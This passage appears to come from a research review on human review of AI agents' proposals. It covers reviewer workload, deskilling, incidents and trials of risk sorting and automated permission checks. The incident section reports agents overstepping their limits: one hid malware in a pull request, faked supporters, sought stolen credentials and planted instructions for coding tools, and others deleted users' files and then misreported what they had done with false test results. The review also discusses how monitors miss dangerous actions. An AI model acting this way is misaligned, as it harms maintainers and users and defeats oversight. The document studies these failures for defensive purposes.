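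Estimates of waiting time differ widely. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Faros AI, a company that sells analytics about developers' work, reported a 441.5% increase in median review time, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption, so its figure includes the effect of a longer queue for everyone's work, but also the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. The 20% figure leaves out most of the queue. The true effect of AI on waiting probably lies between the two estimates.

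*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found negligible differences between agents' and humans' pull requests in files changed, comments and time to merge. If that holds generally, an agent's proposal takes about as much work to review as a person's, and the extra load comes from the number of proposals.

### What reviewers say about the load

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Respondents who had worked at that company or another before their colleagues began writing code with AI compared the periods before and after the change.

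| Experience as a reviewer | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Authors who can't explain their change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that looks right but is subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |

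The last row shows the opposite pattern from the others because agents write a description for every change, while people often didn't write one. The agents' descriptions may or may not be accurate.

Of the respondents, 56% agreed that review drains them more than it used to, and 24% disagreed. These are opinions, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers who struggle with review may have been more likely to respond.

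Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. Several said they used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly and a newcomer's closely, but the author's record no longer helps when they can't tell how much of a change the author has read. One now reviews every change as if an intern had written it. Another recalled an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in the way almost everybody views their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix.

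AI reviewers haven't removed the difficulty of keeping up. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI in their own reviewing, and most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. This is probably because a heavy load leads people to use the tools, but the result is still evidence that the tools alone don't make the load manageable.

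### Open-source projects

Open-source projects, unlike companies that run their own agents, get proposals from strangers, who can produce one in minutes and leave a volunteer to review it. Some projects have responded by restricting pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes limits on how many pull requests people without write access may have open, and projects that have turned pull requests off altogether.

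The developers of the file-transfer tool curl had the same trouble with security reports. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg ended cash rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026, after the team had spent much of its time on worthless reports, many written with AI. Unlike a proposal, a report may contain no change to apply, but someone still has to read it before dismissing it.

These measures save maintainers' time but lose some good contributions. They also distort the evidence, because a project that turns off pull requests disappears from later samples of them. Agent work that developers review inside a conversation, as they can in Delta, a tool from the code-editor company Zed, is missing from those samples too. Studies of open-source review may therefore increasingly cover projects that can handle their review load. This could partly explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that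 the share of unreviewed agent pull requests fell to about 12%.

### Anthropic's report on its own workforce

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. By August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. An employee who only reviewed would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work, or about three minutes in research. Many of these agents can act without a person applying their changes, so the figures measure demand for attention, not the safeguard itself.

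The study also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. At 250 words a minute, it would take 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week (Hochstein, 2026, *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*).

But most of an agent's output is intermediate work, and a reviewer needs only the proposal and the evidence for it. If those came to 1% of the output, an engineer at Anthropic could read them in a little over four hours a week. At 10%, reading them would take the whole working week. Whether the pattern is feasible there depends on how far the output can be condensed, and condensing it adds a risk if the agent decides what the reviewer sees.

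The most widely repeated figure is that "meta-work" grew from 10% to 22% in six months. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, describes it as the share of agent sessions used for writing standing instructions, building monitors, checking output and managing other agents. It is often taken to mean that people now spend a fifth of their time managing agents. Hochstein also treats the measure as time spent, with the infrastructure group highest at 29%. On either reading, it doesn't measure review hours, and some of the work it counts is on tools that let people review less.

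A second figure, 80%, needs even more care because two sources define it differently. According to the Korean summary, agents wait for a person during about 80% of interactive session time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports instead that such waits cause 80% of session delays, which could be a much smaller amount of time. Neely points out that an agent left open overnight counts as waiting even though the person has gone home. An idle agent is also a much smaller problem than an overloaded reviewer, so neither version shows that people are reviewing badly.

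As at the company with the doubling target, the code itself showed no obvious harm. Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people, although the study includes the caveat that engineers chose for themselves when to adopt agents.

### Where the pattern fits badly

During an outage, the wait for approval is part of the damage. Review costs more than it saves on average when

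delay × cost per minute > b × c × H,

where b and c are again the base rate and the catch rate, and H is the cost of a harmful fix. Suppose an outage costs $500 a minute and approval takes 12 minutes, so waiting costs $6,000. If 5% of fixes are harmful, the reviewer catches 40% of those, and a bad fix costs $100,000, review saves only $2,000. But if the bad fix could destroy a database worth $2 million, review saves $40,000. The figures are invented, and a reviewer in a hurry may catch fewer faults than usual. Still, they suggest that the need for speed is a good reason to let an agent restart a server and a bad reason to let it delete data.

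Agents are also poor judges of what deserves a person's attention, so a reviewer with six agents can't rely on their messages to decide which proposal to open first. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this problem to a paper from about twenty years ago, in which Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that automation can only be a good team member if it keeps track of what the people around it are doing and intend to do.

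Waits add up when each proposal depends on the one before. In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer who was 90% busy took an hour on average to return a decision, although reading took only six minutes. A chain of ten dependent proposals would then take ten hours. Combining them into one proposal removes nine of the waits but produces the kind of oversized change that reviewers already complain about. Submitting them all at once also causes problems. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees was on a team with several interdependent pull requests open in parallel, and nobody could tell what merging any one of them would do.

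The safeguard is weakest when the reviewer couldn't have done the work. A person may be able to see that a new web page loads but not that it leaks customers' addresses. Even skilled people have this problem when they work slightly outside their field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced developer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions partly to learn whether people with no coding background can direct an agent through complex technical work. Even if they can, getting an agent to produce something that runs is easier than finding a silent defect in it.

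### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

A reviewer who can do the work today might not be able to in five years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But an operator who seldom runs the process by hand loses the skill to do so, and people are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. The failures left to the operator are also unusual and take more skill to handle than routine operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most investment in operator training.

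Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good overseer needs skill in the task, a current understanding of what the agent is doing, and the habit of questioning it. People build and keep these by looking for evidence and weighing alternatives themselves, which they do less often when they delegate. Newcomers may never acquire them at all. Reviewers with less skill and less attention then approve proposals more readily. Training the next agent on those approvals would reward proposals that are easy to skim, which weakens review further.

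The slogan conflates fatigue with loss of skill, which need different remedies. A tired reviewer partly recovers overnight, as the students in the app store study did, while lost skill comes back only with practice. The slogan is also wrong about the cause of lost skill, which is delegation rather than oversight. An engineer who reviews an agent's fixes but repairs other faults by hand still gets practice, while one who delegates every repair loses that practice whether or not they review the results.

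Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is already running. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first argument is weaker under the propose-then-apply pattern, where the reviewer can take as long as the queue allows. The second is a reason to worry that the effect is large, but it doesn't show that it is. Their paper is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites consists of self-reports and short studies.

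### Evidence that skill declines

The best-known test is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

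A fall of a fifth within months is large, and Bainbridge's argument predicts such a fall. But the study compared different patients at different times, so changes in the mix of patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it. The 95% interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors may also have still been expecting a cue that was no longer there, a habit they could drop faster than they could relearn a skill. A reviewer who only reads proposals gets even less practice at the underlying work than these doctors, who held the instrument themselves throughout.

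The evidence from aviation is more mixed. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a concern for reviewers, whose work is nearly all mental. But the results also suggested that pilots kept these skills better if they stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation, so active oversight may preserve skill better than passive oversight.

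For programmers, the better evidence concerns learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants who used the assistant mainly to ask about concepts scored much higher than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach and may have been more interested to begin with. The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show whether programmers lose existing skills over time.

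Reviewing can also teach reviewers, at least when they find out what they missed, as participants did in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. At the company Newman and colleagues surveyed, 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for understanding the code base and 38% disagreed, while 71% had moved toward questions of design and purpose. Losing the ability to spot low-level mistakes matters less if agents make fewer of them, provided someone can still judge the rest.

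No published study seems to have tracked reviewers' catch rate on agents' proposals for a year or more. Exposure to agents is already considerable, since Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

The supply of future reviewers may be a more immediate concern than the skill of current ones. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring than before, and one interviewee felt like a relay between the author's AI and the code. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, an engineer said that junior colleagues come with questions less often. The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*. Hiring managers there now look for judgment and the ability to work independently, which engineers have usually acquired by doing the junior work that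 agents have taken over.

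## Incidents in which human review failed or held

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get a malicious change into an open-source project. It had no permission to merge code, so it proposed the change and pressed the maintainer to accept it. Experiments and usage records rarely include anyone determined to get a harmful change approved. The incident closely resembles the propose-then-apply pattern, except that the agent came from outside the project and nobody there had asked for its help.

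### A test that reached a real project

The agent was taking part in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents did hacking exercises on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

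Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Gooding recounts in *UK Cyber Test* that coincidental search results led the agent to a public project unrelated to the test. The agent wrongly concluded that compromising the project would get it into the simulated network. It submitted a pull request that hid malicious code behind a plausible bug fix, invented people to vouch for the change, and edited its earlier posts when somebody objected.

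The design of the test explains some of this behaviour. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a mistake in the instructions ruled out the route into the network that the designers had intended. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but notes that some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Willison (2026) similarly found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing filters.

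The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would attack a project in ordinary use, but better evidence about human review, because the maintainer did not know about the test and had to judge the pull request like any other.

### How the attack failed

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the malicious code, but someone else had publicly warned about it first. AISI did not name this person, whom Reuters (2026) later identified as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Demir came across the pull request while looking for projects to contribute to, and he posted a warning on the project's page that the code contained malware.

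The maintainer could then see a plausible fix, a warning from a stranger, and comments insisting that the code was safe from two accounts, both controlled by the agent. Demir told Reuters that the agent's arguments made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Both checks supported his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

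Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have caught the malware without Demir. Demir's role fits the maze experiments, in which an AI's reasons helped people reject its mistakes when the reasons were easy to check. He had the code and could run it, so he didn't have to decide which account sounded more honest. Someone judging only by the discussion would have seen two people against one.

Gooding notes that maintainers often judge a contribution by the contributor's history and by what other users write about it, and that an agent can manufacture both. Requiring two people to approve each change would keep out accounts like these only if the project controls who can approve changes. AI reviewers aren't a simple answer either, because the agent had also planted instructions meant to make developers' AI coding tools run malicious code. But Demir's use of Claude shows that an AI system can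 help when a person asks it the right question.

AISI concludes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. That fairly describes the final decision, but a technical barrier had already slowed the attack. The agent couldn't merge its own code, so it had to spend hours persuading people in public, where a stranger could notice.

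A separate Anthropic test had no human step before release. According to Gooding, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems and stole credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. Together, the two cases suggest that a human step before release helps, but only weakly, because they differ in other ways.

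The barrier also depends on people keeping their credentials safe, so an organisation that withholds credentials from its agents has to protect the computers of the people who hold them. SC Media reports that the agent emailed malicious files to two developers, partly to steal the GitHub credentials it needed to merge the change itself. AISI couldn't establish whether anyone opened the files.

Some of the agents' code also ran without anyone approving it. While Demir was testing the malware, the agent could briefly run commands inside his isolated environment, though it obtained no credentials there. In another run, an agent's code ran in at least 53 containers of a GitHub service that processes software dependencies automatically, but AISI found no sign that it escaped. Refusing to merge a change doesn't prevent harm from code that a reviewer or an automatic job has already run.

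AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer and Demir still had to fend off an attack from a test they never agreed to join, and the project's users would have suffered most of the damage if the maintainer had been persuaded. AISI learned of the incident only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this lack of monitoring was the common failure in several recent incidents at different organisations.

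Refusing a proposal can also be unpleasant for the reviewer. In February, Willison (2026) described how Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request from an account that appeared to belong to an autonomous agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The proposed change was a minor speed improvement in which Shambaugh had not found malware, so the case is not evidence of how often reviewers catch harmful changes. But it shows that an agent may put public pressure on a reviewer after a refusal as well as before.

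### What AISI found in October

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why the model pursued the attack. Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas" during the incident, so it might have attacked them only because it took them for part of the exercise.

The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation in a simulation. The researchers returned the model to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far, and the researchers edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

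With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked.

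An agent's good answers to questions about a harmful action are therefore not reliable evidence that it won't propose one. Asking might still help a reviewer, because the models often gave the right answer about an attack they went on to make. But the answers weren't always sound. Mythos 5 sometimes inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, which many human developers also have. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning".

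Such reasoning could mislead an automated check that reads it, just as an agent's explanation can mislead a human reviewer. In a different incident with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they classified the main reason in its written reasoning.

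| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

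The last column matters for the propose-then-apply pattern because a missing credential is a practical obstacle. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its reasons suggest it might have if the attack had been easier. A low rate of attempts by such a model may reflect the barriers around it more than its own restraint, so it would be a mistake to remove the barriers because the model has behaved well.

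Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but the improvement is hard to interpret because they also suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated and might behave differently on the real internet. The scenarios were also all hacking exercises, and an agent that edits server settings for an ordinary company has much less reason to consider an attack.

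### File damage by coding agents

Most incidents involve no deception and happen to people using their own agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage.

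The researchers judged that human review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, usually because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports fell into both groups. The model contributed to more reports (168), for example by misunderstanding the task, and the software around the model contributed to still more (218).

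These agents ran with their users' own rights, so the reports concern permission prompts and their absence, not the pattern in which an agent proposes a change and a human applies it. In the 80 cases of automatic approval, nobody was reviewing individual actions any more, so these were not cases of a reviewer missing the danger. As in the usage records, many people had switched off prompts altogether. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce. That is plausible, but public reports of damage can't establish each user's reason.

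A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Under the propose-then-apply pattern, changing a setting would not have let the agent delete files itself.

The 31 uninformative prompts are more relevant to the pattern. They showed the user a command but not its effect. A request to run a Python project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Another prompt showed a dense line of generated code for replacing one word in a file, and included an option to stop being asked about commands of that kind. A person who copies an agent's command into a terminal and runs it sees no more than these users did. Having a human apply the change helps with this problem only if the reviewer can see what the change will do, as with a saved Terraform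 plan.

In 40% of the reports where the outcome was known, users suffered damage that nobody could undo, including to personal files without a backup. Recovery was easy in 31% and took considerable effort in the remaining 29%. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm spread beyond the user's project to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords.

The agents often failed to report their own mistakes. Where their reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened and 21% recognised the harm and apologised. The other 11% made false claims, such as invented test results. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. A reviewer who read only an agent's closing summary would therefore have missed much of this damage.

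The percentages warrant some caution. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. Deciding whether review "contributed" takes judgement, especially when a report is short and its writer is angry. The figures show that absent and uninformative review both occur in practice, but not how often review fails among all the prompts that people answer.

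### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Court filings are a good test of whether people review better when they are personally liable for what they approve. They also closely follow the propose-then-apply pattern. A chatbot can draft a legal argument, but only someone with the right to appear before the court can sign and file it, and the signature makes that person answerable for the contents.

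In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided by a federal court in New York in June 2023, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research and draft a response to the airline's request to dismiss the case. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, reviewed and signed the response, which cited several court decisions that didn't exist.

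LoDuca saw a fluent legal document from a colleague he had known for many years. He checked it for style and obvious errors but read none of the decisions it cited. Anyone who looked up the cases could easily have found the fault, and the airline's lawyers soon reported that they couldn't find them. When the judge asked for copies, the two men submitted apparent extracts that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had earlier asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

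The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges who had been falsely credited with the invented decisions. He found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The other side's lawyers had also spent time searching for the invented decisions.

The ruling helps explain why liability didn't produce a proper check. Schwartz told the court he hadn't realised ChatGPT could invent cases. In the models of checking discussed earlier, a reviewer weighs the consequences of missing a fault by how likely a fault seems, so even a severe penalty has little effect on someone who believes faults can't occur. LoDuca trusted his colleague rather than the software, and he didn't check properly either.

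That explanation became less convincing as such cases continued after news of them had spread. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with material invented by AI. Many involved people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of careless lawyers. The database also leaves out lawyers who checked their drafts and removed the false citations, so it can't show that liability has no effect.

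### Why incidents can't give a catch rate

Almost every collection of incidents has the same gap. A failure that causes damage may become news, but a reviewer who refuses a bad proposal usually has nothing to report. Damage that nobody notices also goes unrecorded. The public therefore sees an unknown share of the failures and probably a much smaller share of the successes.

Suppose reviewers face 1,000 harmful proposals, and 60 of their failures become public. If one failure in five becomes public, the reviewers missed 300 proposals and caught 70%. If only one in ten does, they missed 600 and caught 40%. The published incidents would look the same in both cases. Counting published successes wouldn't help much without knowing what share of all successes became public.

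The reports of file damage show signs of this filtering. Where user awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and about 8% remained unaware. Silent damage may be more common than this, because a user who never notices a missing file won't report it. In Zhong and colleagues' data, security researchers reported all the cases in which users remained unaware.

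The AISI incident is unusual because the institute went back through all 122 runs (212,840 messages) and so could count the runs in which nothing went wrong. This gives a rate for the agents' behaviour under those conditions, but almost no information about reviewers, because only one maintainer is known to have decided on a malicious pull request. One success in one attempt is consistent with any catch rate above 5% at 95% confidence. Even the testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands would succeed on a single attempt about one time in seven.

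Searching old transcripts can uncover agents' actions that nobody noticed at the time, but a search may miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining access to other organisations' systems. In August 2026, the company discovered that the scan had overlooked some transcripts, and it found a fourth case, from January, among them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. AISI has also been searching older transcripts, and had scanned about 40,000 when it disclosed its incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

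Those searches covered transcripts that the two organisations held. Outsiders rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, warns in its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that there may be much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

Invented legal citations are probably among the review failures most likely to be discovered. The opposing side has a strong motive to check them, anyone with a legal database can do so, and judges publish their decisions. No opponent is looking for a faulty server setting, so a company could have far more review failures than it knows about.

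## Trials of measures meant to improve review

An organisation that suspects its reviewers miss faults can send them fewer requests, let a program decide the routine ones, add a second reviewer, make reviewers form a view before they see the agent's, or plant test proposals to measure how many faults they catch. A better review screen also helps, although Hossain and colleagues warn that a summary of a proposal's effects gives reviewers one more thing to take on trust.

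Not all of these remedies keep a person as the only one able to apply a change.

| Measure | Does a person still have to apply every change? |
|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | No, if low-risk changes go ahead unreviewed; yes, if the sorting only decides how closely a person reads |
| Automated check | No, if it replaces the reviewer; yes, if it only screens proposals first |
| Second human reviewer | Yes |
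| Questions that make the reviewer think first | Yes |
| Planted test proposals | Yes |

Most of the trials involve permission prompts or tasks outside computing, so they are better evidence of how people respond to each measure than of how much it would improve the review of privileged changes.

### Sorting requests by risk

The obvious way to reduce a reviewer's workload is to ask only about actions that could do lasting harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes this approach in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator requires the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and to keep watching while it works on sensitive sites such as email. It declines the riskiest tasks. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how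 hard they are to undo. They argue that, judged by the action alone, an agent that reads records unsupervised is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

Confining an agent to a sandbox also removes many approval requests. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. But a privileged change has to take effect outside the sandbox, so sandboxing removes few of the requests that matter most here.

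People don't necessarily review requests more closely when they receive fewer of them. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day of 18 actions, one group of 44 people saw only the requests that a language model selected. The model let eight actions through, all of them part of the user's task, and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group stopped 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for people who answered all 18 prompts. The difference may be due to chance, but the filter clearly didn't produce a large gain, even though it raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%. It saved each person about 22 seconds. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about developers who answer hundreds.

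Real filters also make mistakes. Yan built a program that sorted software tools into categories, such as spending money or deleting something, based on the developers' descriptions. When a simulated user forbade a category, the program missed 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Turan found that when a language model scored 125 deliberately difficult actions, catching every dangerous one required flagging nearly all the safe ones too.

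A program can also learn a person's rules from their past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked roughly 200 people which personal data an imaginary assistant could share with other software, such as a travel-booking service. Each answer could apply once or permanently. A language model predicted each person's permanent answers from their other answers and those of similar people, and got 85.1% right.

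The model's overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because people had agreed to share in 69% of the cases and a program that always said yes would have been right that often. The model also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. When it answered only if it was confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of the requests to the user. The test excluded answers that applied to one occasion only, which may be the hardest to predict.

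Rules learned from people's decisions can also reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. Sharing data differs from making a privileged change, but the same problem applies, because a program that learned from a reviewer who approved nearly everything would also approve nearly everything.

All these filters let some actions go ahead without a person. An organisation can keep the guarantee by using risk scores only to decide how closely somebody reads each proposal. In the earlier capacity example, reliable sorting of this kind cut the calculated number of harmful proposals that got through from 2.0 a day to 0.4, but no published trial seems to have tested it with real reviewers.

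### How automated checks work

Several published tests cover Claude Code's auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan now start in this mode.

Anthropic describes auto mode as sorting actions by risk. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check by a language model, as do some changes that are easy to review and undo. The model checks the rest, starting with a quick yes-or-no decision that errs toward blocking. If the first result is to block, the model checks the action again with more detailed reasoning. The second check cut the share of ordinary actions that auto mode blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous ones it missed from 6.6% to 17%.

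Anthropic gives the model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the model performed worse. Human reviewers might also do better if they looked at the change before reading the agent's case for it.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Dangerous requests are probably more common in those sessions, which should help users notice them, but Anthropic gives no figures on how well users handle them.

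The low rate of false alarms matters as much as the catch rate. If 10 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, a check with the published error rates would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about four harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be justified. The share was below 2% for a reviewer with the error rates of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

### Why the measured error rates differ

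Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. The 81% figure, which BestHub's article quoted, comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old computing job for a particular ticket when similarly named jobs, some belonging to the user's colleagues, must keep running.

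The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 exceeded what the user had authorised, and auto mode stopped 27.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment with testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's simulated data leaks | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
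| Anthropic's own incidents | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Apollo Research, before and after improvements | Synthetic attacks | 12%, then 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the check examined | 91 unauthorised actions | 70.3% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 unauthorised actions | 81.0% |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 belonged to a category that auto mode allows without consulting the check. The check missed 70.3% of the other 91, but a user in those tasks would have been unprotected against 81% of all 142.

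Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how hard the cases were. A command that would wipe a disk looks dangerous in almost any context, whereas cancelling a job is wrong only if it is somebody else's job. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Ji and colleagues tested exactly this judgement about the user's agreement, and they say their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

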